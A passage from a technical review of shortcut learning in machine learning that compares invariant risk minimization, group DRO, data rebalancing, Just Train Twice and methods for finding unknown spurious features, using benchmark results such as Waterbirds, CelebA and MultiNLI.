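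This proves that the training objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorize them. The result is still a problem for IRM, which is meant to help in environments unlike those in training.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

The objection from Kamath and colleagues applies even to a problem as simple as Colored MNIST. They reduce each image to two bits, digit and color. The digit agrees with the label 90% of the time. The color agrees with it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The table gives the square loss, with $\lambda$ in IRMv1 so large that its penalty must be zero.

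| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, solved exactly | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the color more than ERM does. True invariance requires the prediction to match the average label for every value of the representation, whereas a zero gradient requires only that the errors balance overall. When digit and color agree, IRMv1 predicts 0.96, but the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When they disagree, it predicts 0.29, but the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The predictions are too high in the first case and too low in the second, and these errors cancel in both environments.

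Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. IRMv1 would choose the same predictor no matter how many environments were added in which the color agrees with the label more than 72% of the time. The practical harm is smaller than it looks in the table, because all three predictors follow the digit and differ only in confidence. In neural networks trained on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly.

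Kamath and colleagues also show that requiring exact invariance can fail when data are limited. In one example, they shifted the agreement rates of three environments by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might. After the shift, the best predictor with zero penalty always output zero. The penalty weight $\lambda$ must be large enough to outweigh the shortcut but small enough to tolerate noise, and there is no principled way to choose it from the training environments.

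### Replies and repairs

Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They could not prove a guarantee for nonlinear models, and they left open whether their penalty might accept predictors that are not invariant, which it turned out it can. They also argued that two environments were often enough in practice, and Kamath and colleagues partly support this. They prove that if a single family of environments varies smoothly enough, and inputs and labels have finitely many values, almost any two environments suffice for exact IRM to identify what is invariant across the whole family. Their corresponding proof for the version behind IRMv1 requires infinitely many environments.

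Several groups have proposed fixes. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) recasts training as a game, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) tries to go beyond the linear models that the original guarantee covers. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the approach to data without labels. Another early alternative penalizes differences in loss between environments. It would not help with the two features in the example above, because their sum has the same distribution in both training environments and therefore gives the same loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that their results also apply to this method and several similar ones.

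### DomainBed and the choice of model

How often these failures happen can only be determined by experiment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight methods designed to work in new environments, including IRM. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST and one that uses the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues. Another, PACS, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object.

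They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. Each method got 20 random choices of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They then compared three ways of choosing among the 20 models:

- by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments
- by leaving out each training environment in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out
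- by accuracy on some images from the test environment, which a developer would not have.

The table shows the resulting accuracy. The last two columns are averages calculated from their results for the six other datasets.

| Model chosen by | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Other datasets, ERM | Other datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
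| Leaving one out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

The Colored MNIST scores are averages over hiding each of the three environments in turn, so they are not comparable with those of the original experiment. On this dataset, IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers used test data to choose models. In the original training environments, following the color gives 85% accuracy and following the digit gives 75%, so choosing the model with the best score on such data favors the one that follows the color and undoes whatever the penalty achieved. Holding out one of the two training environments to choose models doesn't help either, because only one remains for training and the relationship between color and label is constant within it.

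Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing models. Whichever rule they used, no method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point. Their ERM models also outperformed the published results of specialized methods, for instance scoring 85.7% on PACS against 84.5%. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images). Some earlier gains over ERM may therefore reflect a poorly tuned baseline, though the specialized methods might benefit from the same improvements.

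### Results from 2025 and 2026

ERM has remained hard to beat. Teterwak and colleagues (2025) improved its starting weights, optimization and training procedure, and report that the result, ERM++, outperforms all recent methods on DomainBed.

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognizing activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. Twelve alternatives to ERM rarely beat it consistently. Changing the network's architecture helped more, and combinations of changes often outperformed each change alone. Model selection again limited the gains. For the most elaborate combinations, choosing models by their scores on the training environments gave 53% of the improvement that choosing with test data gave when the dataset changed, and 26% when the phone's position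 on the body changed.

The evidence is more mixed for models that combine several kinds of input. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks with ERM and eight specialized methods, choosing models by their scores in the training environments. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, but their results vary a lot by task. The last column of the table gives results for a model trained directly on the test environment.

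| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen activities (video, audio and motion) | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, audio and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The middle column makes the methods look better than they are, because a different method won on kitchen activities than on the other two tasks, and nobody could have known the winners beforehand. One method that did very well on kitchen activities came last on motor faults, below ERM. Still, MOOSA had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten main comparisons, so "marginal" understates its advantage. MOOSA gives the network extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another. Its success is evidence for learning richer features, but it provides little evidence about whether IRM's kind of invariance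 works.

### Why is ERM so hard to beat?

The benchmarks may be poor tests of shortcut removal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environments differ in how the images look but probably not in how an image determines its label. A cartoon of a dog is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, but no cue has switched to predicting a different label. They also question whether anyone should expect such a network to recognize cartoons, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier. Better pretraining has since nearly solved that task. Zhu and colleagues reached 98.6% on PACS by training only a linear classifier on the output of a large CLIP model. CLIP's training data probably included many cartoons and sketches, so these may no longer count as new environments.

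Another explanation is that researchers have too few environments. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) show in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assuming only that some rule works reasonably well in every environment, that a learner that minimizes its worst error across enough randomly drawn environments will do well in nearly all new ones. The number of environments needed is at most roughly proportional to the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. A neural network's VC dimension can be huge, while PACS offers three training environments. But this bound is for the worst case, and similar environments require far fewer.

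Zhu and colleagues argue that ERM does well because it is close to optimal on these benchmarks. If the same classifier is best in every environment, ERM on pooled data will approach it, given enough data and a flexible enough model, and knowing the environment cannot improve on that. Knowing the environment does help under what they call posterior drift, when the best answer for the same input differs between environments, as when annotators disagree about what is offensive.

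Suppose one group of annotators calls each sentence offensive 80% of the time, and an equally large group does so 20% of the time. A classifier given only the sentence can be right just 50% of the time, while one also given the annotator's group can be right 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gain in accuracy from adding the group is always at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in probability between the best and second-best answers once the group is known (0.6 in the example), and $\epsilon$ is the probability that two randomly drawn groups have different best answers for the same input (0.5). The guaranteed gain in the example is therefore 15 percentage points, half the actual gain of 30.

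One test used sentences that 1,481 annotators had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale, often disagreeing. Accuracy was 49.1% for empirical risk minimization (ERM) and 48.1% for invariant risk minimization (IRM). When the model also received the annotator's demographic profile, such as age and where they grew up, accuracy rose to 90.5%. The improvement came entirely from the added information, and it is surprisingly large for a demographic profile. In a similar experiment, giving a model 20 other reviews by the same Amazon customer raised its accuracy in predicting star ratings only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

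Colored MNIST is also a case of posterior drift, because the best label for the same red digit changes when the relationship between color and label reverses. IRM discards the color, which limits accuracy to 75%. In the test environment, where the color is usually wrong, a classifier could be right 90% of the time by predicting the opposite of what the color indicates. But it would need some description of the environment to detect the reversal, and it could not learn how to do so from two training environments in which the color is usually right.

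## Does training for the worst case remove shortcuts?

Invariance methods look for a rule that holds equally well in every environment. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) has a more direct aim, which is to keep the loss low on every distribution the model might meet. The developer chooses a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of such distributions, and training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big].$$

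If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, this is ERM. Suppose instead that it contains two groups, which make up 95% and 5% of the training data, and every mixture of them. The two objectives can then prefer different models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the large group | 1% | 4% |
| Error in the small group | 40% | 10% |
| Average error | 2.95% | 4.3% |
| Worst-group error | 40% | 10% |

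ERM selects model A and worst-group training selects model B. Which is better depends on where the model will be used. If the small group makes up a share $s$ of cases there, the average error is $1 + 39s$ percent for A and $4 + 6s$ percent for B, so B is more accurate overall once the small group exceeds 9% of cases. Even below that, a developer may prefer B because A's error rate is much higher on the small group.

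### Choosing the set of distributions

A common choice is a ball around the training data $\hat{P}$, which *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) writes as

$$\mathcal{Q} = \{Q : D(Q, \hat{P}) \le \eta\}$$

for some measure of distance $D$ and radius $\eta$. If $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the ball contains only reweighted versions of the training set, because any distribution that includes a new input is infinitely far away. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticizes such balls for leaving out relevant distributions.

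Divergence balls also include too many irrelevant distributions. Putting all the weight on 5% of the training examples gives a divergence of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, whichever 5% is chosen. A ball wide enough to include a real group of that size therefore includes every arbitrary collection of the same size.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A ball based on it can include new inputs, and at radius zero it reduces to ERM, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes. But this distance is poorly suited to many shortcuts. Replacing the lake behind a bird with a forest changes most of the pixels in a photograph. If distance is measured by changes in pixels, a ball large enough to allow that change would also allow replacing the bird while keeping the old label.

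Sagawa and colleagues warn that a set that is too wide produces overly pessimistic models, because training prepares them for implausible distributions at the expense of likely ones. They use mixtures of known groups instead:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_g q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1\Big\}.$$

A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst distribution in the set is therefore always a single group, and training minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. This set allows large shifts, but only in the proportions of groups the developer has named.

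### Why not protect every subpopulation?

A developer without group labels could try to protect every subpopulation that makes up at least 5% of the data. With 2,000 cases, that means every collection of 100 or more. The collection with the highest average loss consists of the 100 cases with the highest losses, since adding or swapping in any other case cannot raise the average. If $\ell_{(1)} \ge \ell_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the losses in descending order and $\alpha$ is the minimum share, then

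$$\max_{|S| \ge \alpha n} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} \ell_{(i)}.$$

Guarding against every subpopulation that makes up at least 5% of the data means minimizing the average loss on the worst 5% of cases, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). No such group can have a higher average loss than the CVaR, so keeping it low protects them all.

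The guarantee can be too conservative to be useful. Among 2,000 cases, model A makes 59 errors and model B makes 86. The worst 5% contains 100 cases, enough to include all of either model's errors, so the error rate there is 59% for A and 86% for B. The robust objective therefore selects the same model as ERM, because the worst "subpopulation" combines mistakes from both groups. Training uses a smoother loss than the error rate, which can change the ranking, but the experiments below suggest that the problem also occurs in practice.

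### Group DRO step by step

Sagawa and colleagues train with group labels, using an algorithm that adjusts the model and the group weights together:

1. Give every group the same weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw an example from one of the groups and calculate its loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
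4. Update the model by gradient descent, with the step multiplied by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.5, and $\eta_q = 0.1$. If the losses stayed the same for 20 updates per group, the second group's weight would rise from 50% to 94%. In practice, the second group's loss falls as training puts more weight on it, and another group may then become the worst. An earlier algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step, which could make training unstable. Adjusting the weights gradually takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

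### When the network fits every training example

Group DRO does little to remove shortcuts if the network can reach zero loss on every training example. The average loss and the worst-group loss are then both zero, so the network minimizes both objectives even if it relies on the background and has memorized the examples where the background doesn't match the label.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the two objectives with and without regularization. They regularized with either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping, to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

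| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| Best settings for each method | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

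With standard training, group DRO barely helped on CelebA and MultiNLI. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, even though the networks trained with and without it both classified every training image correctly, so how a network reaches a perfect fit can also matter.

A strongly regularized model can't fit every training example, so the training objective affects which ones it gets wrong. With a strong weight penalty on Waterbirds, ERM got only 35.7% of the worst group's *training* images right, while group DRO got 97.5%. The second and third rows exaggerate group DRO's advantage, because ERM did worse in those rows than it did without the extra regularization. The last row is a fairer comparison, and its gains range from 11 to 41 points. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

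Accuracy also falls more between training and test data for small groups. In the Waterbirds network with the weight penalty, it fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

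### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a first model's mistakes instead of group labels. They train a network by ERM for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network from scratch, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times, such as 20 or 50.

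The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut and misses the exceptions. If it trains for too long, it memorizes the exceptions too and leaves no mistakes to collect. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, but much shorter or longer training did not.

The collected mistakes on Waterbirds included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the collection, compared with about 1% of the training set. From the reported figures, about 27% were landbirds on water and more than half were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network missed the waterbirds on water because waterbirds are rare overall. Removing these images from the collection lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so the method works partly by correcting the imbalance between the two labels.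 Replacing every collected image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the number of images from each group mattered more than which images they were.

Averaged over four datasets, Just Train Twice closed about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. CVaR gained much less. On Waterbirds, it scored 75.9%, against 72.6% for ERM and 86.7% for Just Train Twice. CVaR's set of highest-loss examples kept changing during training, and at times it contained as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. When the researchers similarly updated the collection of mistakes in Just Train Twice every 10 passes through the data, its accuracy fell to 77.1%.

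### Is rebalancing enough?

If the composition of the training data is what matters, a developer with group labels could simply balance the groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested this by running every method with 50 randomly chosen settings, five times each. Reweighting draws examples from each group, or each label, equally often. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

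| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting labels | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
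| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

ERM did far better in this comparison than in the earlier experiments. On CelebA, it scored 79.7%, up from 47.2% in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Much of the advantage that earlier papers reported over ERM may therefore come from how they tuned ERM, as also seems to have happened with methods for training across environments. The learning rate may partly explain the difference. Barsbey and colleagues argue that large learning rates give exceptions more influence, which would make some versions of ERM a kind of reweighting.

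Subsampling groups leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, yet this method had the highest score on that dataset. It is also less sensitive to training settings. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, its average score fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting groups. Idrissi and colleagues offer an explanation based on linear models, which approach the maximum-margin solution in long training. Removing examples can change that solution, while reweighting them does not.

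*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, discarding data to balance the groups improves the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. A larger group usually contains more of these extremes, which can shift the decision boundary away from where it should be.

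Group DRO had a clear advantage only on MultiNLI, where it scored 8.4 points above the next best method. Only about 7% of the training examples contain the negation words that act as the spurious feature, so most of what a model has to learn has nothing to do with them. Subsampling throws away 96% of the data to remove this fairly minor shortcut, while group DRO can adjust the weight on each group during training. Sagawa and colleagues also show that for losses with several separate minima, there may be no fixed set of weights that gives the same solution as group DRO.

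A wider comparison supports a cautious view of all these methods. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. The algorithms improved accuracy on subgroups under some kinds of shift but not others, and models with higher worst-group accuracy did worse on other important measures.

### Selecting data by memorization

Fazla and Hashemi combine the idea of learning from a first network's mistakes with subsampling. Their 2026 method estimates how hard each example's spurious and core features are to learn:

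1. Train a first network for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass through the data, give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which strengthens the shortcut.
2. Freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities to its outputs. Examples that fit the shortcut are then already nearly right, so the second network learns mainly from the others.
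3. Record each example's average loss over the training of each network. This average is a cheap stand-in for a memorization score, which measures how much a model's prediction for an example depends on having trained on it.
4. Use the first network's losses to split the data into likely exceptions and the rest.
5. Select the likely exceptions first, then fill the remaining places from the rest. For small subsets, choose these examples so that they cover the full range of difficulty in the second network.
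6. Train an ordinary network on the selected data.

This approach reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the training data, compared with 81.2% for ERM with balanced labels and 62.2% for ERM on a random tenth of the data. On a version of UrbanCars where only the background was spurious, it scored 84.3%, compared with 71.3% for group DRO.

Much of the gain comes from rebalancing. About 5% of Waterbirds images are exceptions, so a subset that has a tenth of the data and includes every exception is about half exceptions. Fazla and Hashemi reached 92.7% accuracy by using the true group labels to include all the exceptions and choosing the rest of the subset at random. The difficulty scores matter more on their colored-digit dataset, where this procedure reached 71.7% and the full method reached 83.4% without group labels.

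Like Just Train Twice, the method relies on the network learning the spurious feature first. If the core feature were easier to learn, the first network would instead misclassify birds that are hard to recognize. If the correlation had no exceptions, neither method would have useful examples to select.

### Choosing a model without group labels

A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose its settings. Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to decide how long to train the first network in Just Train Twice and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The two lower scores are below those of their ERM models, whose settings they had chosen with group labels.

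For all seven methods that Idrissi and colleagues tested, choosing a model by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, so group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training one. A developer may not need many group labels, though. Just Train Twice still scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 group-labelled validation images.

This dependence has persisted. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison used group information to select the final model, including those designed to work without it. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst *label* is a surprisingly effective partial substitute that needs no group labels. It should work best when the worst group makes up a large share of the examples with its label, since otherwise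 the other examples will hide the group's errors.

Fazla and Hashemi avoided tuning by copying common settings from earlier studies, an advantage over Just Train Twice. But those studies often used group labels to find good settings for the same datasets, so the copied settings probably reflect some of that information. The developer also has to decide how much data to keep, which is hard for a new dataset without group labels. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from 91.9% with a tenth of the data to 83.7% with four fifths, while on another dataset, MetaShift, keeping two fifths worked best.

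### Wrong labels

A mislabelled example looks much like an exception to a shortcut. If someone labels a photo of a landbird on land "waterbird", the photo has a high loss whether the network relies on the background or recognizes birds perfectly. Just Train Twice would repeat it many times, and CVaR would concentrate on it.

Group labels don't solve the problem, because a group is defined partly by the label. Suppose 1% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong. About 35 landbirds on land would join the group "waterbirds on land", which has only 56 real members, and 39% of the group would then be mislabelled. With 5% wrong labels, the figure would be 77%, and a perfect bird classifier would appear to fail on most of the group. Worst-group training would then push the model to fit the wrong labels. Early stopping might limit the damage by keeping the network from memorizing those labels, but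 a validation set with the same errors would be a poor guide to when to stop.

### Several spurious features at once

Group DRO protects only against the spurious features that define its groups. Suppose a model has to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object in the image match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other. If the developer defines groups by label and background alone, a rule that uses only the second object has a 5% error rate in all four groups. That rule misclassifies every car shown with the wrong kind of object, but it would still beat a rule that uses the cars themselves and has an 8% error rate.

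Adding the second object to the definition gives eight groups, and each further two-valued feature doubles the number, so the smallest groups soon become tiny. In a training set of 8,000 images, only about 20 would conflict with both the background and the object. Groups can also overlap, as in CivilComments, where one comment may mention several demographic groups. Liu and colleagues could not apply group DRO to the 16 overlapping groups in their test, so they trained it on four broader ones, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any demographic group. Group DRO then did only slightly better than Just Train Twice (69.9% against 69.3%). Exact groups may not always be necessary, however. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO kept its high worst-group accuracy in supplementary experiments with imperfectly specified groups.

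Methods that learn from a first network's mistakes may find only the strongest shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi extend their theory of early training to several spurious features. Each one pulls on the prediction with a force $\beta(2p-1)$, where $\beta$ is its strength and $p$ is how often it matches the label. The core feature pulls with force $\beta_c$. An example's loss rises at first if

$$\sum_{\text{conflicting}} \beta_k(2p_k - 1) \;>\; \beta_c + \sum_{\text{matching}} \beta_k(2p_k - 1).$$

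Suppose the forces are 3 for the background, 0.5 for the second object and 1 for the car. If only the background conflicts with an image's label, the loss on that image rises, because 3 is more than the combined 1.5 of the object and the car. If only the second object conflicts, the loss does not rise, because 0.5 is less than the combined 4 of the background and the car. The first network's early mistakes are therefore images whose background conflicts with the label, and in 95% of them the second object still matches it. Repeating those images would weaken the background shortcut but leave the second object as reliable a predictor of the label as before.

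## How can unknown shortcuts be found and corrected?

Most remedies for shortcuts require someone to name the spurious feature first, either to train a model or to choose its settings. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that in medicine, the failures that matter do not always correspond to the information developers have about each patient. A developer who does not know the spurious feature can look for patterns in the model's errors, examine which parts of the input affect its output, or ask a language model to suggest possible features.

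### Patterns in the errors

Medical labels are usually coarse. An X-ray labelled "collapsed lung" may show a large or small collapse, with or without a chest drain, and a model can do well on average while failing on one of these groups. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They looked for it by adding finer labels, inspecting errors and clustering images automatically, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

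Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated the search:

1. Convert each image into a list of numbers with a model such as CLIP, which gives similar numbers to images and text with the same meaning.
2. Group the images by content, true label and the classifier's prediction, so that similar errors end up together.
3. Use the same model to find a phrase that describes each group.

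For a bird classifier that has learned to rely on the sky, one group might contain false alarms on pictures of empty skies.

To test Domino, the researchers built 1,235 cases in which a classifier did badly on a known subset. They checked how many of the top ten images in a discovered group belonged to that subset. Domino found 36% of the subsets, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the subset exactly in 35% of cases. Ten good examples may be enough for a person to recognize a problem, but Domino missed nearly two thirds of the subsets.

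*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that clustering can miss failures caused by how an image was taken, because deep networks learn to ignore such details. But a classifier that relies on such a detail has not learned to ignore it, so the warning applies mainly when the clustering uses a different model's representation, as Domino does. A more basic limit is that clustering a model's errors cannot reveal a shortcut that causes no errors. This happens when the cue matches the label in every available example, as it did for the stars and moons.

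### Attribution maps

Attribution maps, such as the heatmaps that revealed the copyright marks on horse pictures, can reveal a shortcut even when the model makes no errors. But some of these maps stay nearly the same when researchers replace the network's weights with random ones, as Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) note in *RoentMod*. Such a map may show little more than the edges in the image. Someone also has to look through many maps and recognize the cue, which is hard if people cannot see it, as with signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan.

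Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replace inspection by eye with a statistical comparison called OSCAR. It uses three networks: the one under audit, a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a network trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as sex. For each network, OSCAR divides the attribution maps into regions and ranks the regions by their typical importance. If $r_{ta}$ is the correlation between the rankings of the audited network $t$ and the attribute network $a$, and $b$ is the balanced reference, the main measure is the partial correlation

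$$\rho = \frac{r_{ta} - r_{tb}\,r_{ab}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{ab}^2)}}.$$

This removes agreement that the reference network shares, for instance because all three networks depend mostly on the center of the image. If $r_{ta}$ is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.7, $\rho$ is only 0.22.

The researchers trained networks to recognize blond hair on 10,000 photographs, only 50 of which broke the link between hair color and gender. In the comparison of maps, the partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, but it became negative when the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%. A simple classifier, however, predicted gender from a ResNet-50's features about equally well whether the training data were skewed (AUC 0.98) or balanced (0.97). The comparison of maps therefore tracked reliance on gender much better than a measure of what the network encoded.

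Achara and colleagues also used the maps to weaken the influence of regions associated with gender. This raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. On chest X-rays, where signs of sex are more spread out, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and for a second architecture it fell slightly.

OSCAR can locate only shortcuts that a developer already suspects, because it needs labels for the suspected attribute. It also needs enough examples where the shortcut fails to train the balanced reference network, and a developer who has those examples could often use that network instead.

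### From a suggested pattern to a test

Language models can suggest cues that nobody has labelled. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, applied this idea to classifiers trained on MultiNLI, the dataset in which crowd workers' habits left clues to the answers:

1. Show GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and ask for surface patterns. Each pattern must come with a line of code that answers true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never".
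2. Repair faulty code and merge duplicates. This reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
3. Run the code on the examples. Keep patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, then select the ten with the highest scores.
4. Look at examples that have the pattern but a different label. A classifier that relies on the pattern will choose the associated label too often.
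5. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite examples so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the new version without seeing the intended answer.
6. Compare the classifier's predictions before and after the edit.

The odds of contradiction were 2.9 times as high when the hypothesis contained a negation word. Removing negation from 421 examples lowered the probability BERT assigned to contradiction by an average of 7.9 percentage points. The final test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, so two models can learn different rules from the same artifacts.

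The pattern with the strongest association, which paired words like "always" in the premise with words like "never" in the hypothesis, failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it, because the test had only 27 examples and the average drop was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for negation.

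The same code can sort training data into the groups needed for a remedy such as last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments, retraining BERT's last layer on such groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by people. Last-layer retraining did not help on MultiNLI, but the best of several other methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

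One of the ten patterns for CivilComments was a list of insults such as "idiot", and removing it had the largest effect. Designers of a toxicity filter would probably want it to respond to insults. The test can show that a model uses a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious.

### Editing a review

Edited examples can also become training data, a technique that researchers call counterfactual data augmentation. An editor can change the core feature and the label while leaving everything else alone, or change the spurious feature and keep the label. Suppose a model has to judge whether a film review is positive, and most reviews of horror films in the data are negative:

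| Version | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A slow horror film. I hated it. | Negative |
| Core feature changed | A slow horror film. I loved it. | Positive |
| Spurious feature changed | A slow comedy. I hated it. | Negative |

If 80 of 100 horror reviews are negative, adding a copy of each, edited to give the opposite verdict, produces 200 horror reviews, of which $80 + 20 = 100$ are negative, so the word "horror" no longer predicts the verdict. The same edit balances every other word that the editor leaves unchanged, including cues that nobody has thought of. Changing the genre instead can also balance "horror", but only if the editor already suspects that genre is a shortcut.

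The drawback in the same example is that the word "slow" also ends up in as many positive as negative reviews, although a slow pace is a legitimate reason to dislike a film. The model instead learns to rely on the words that editors tend to change.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A revision took about five minutes. The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent neural network.

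| Trained on | Tested on original reviews | Tested on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

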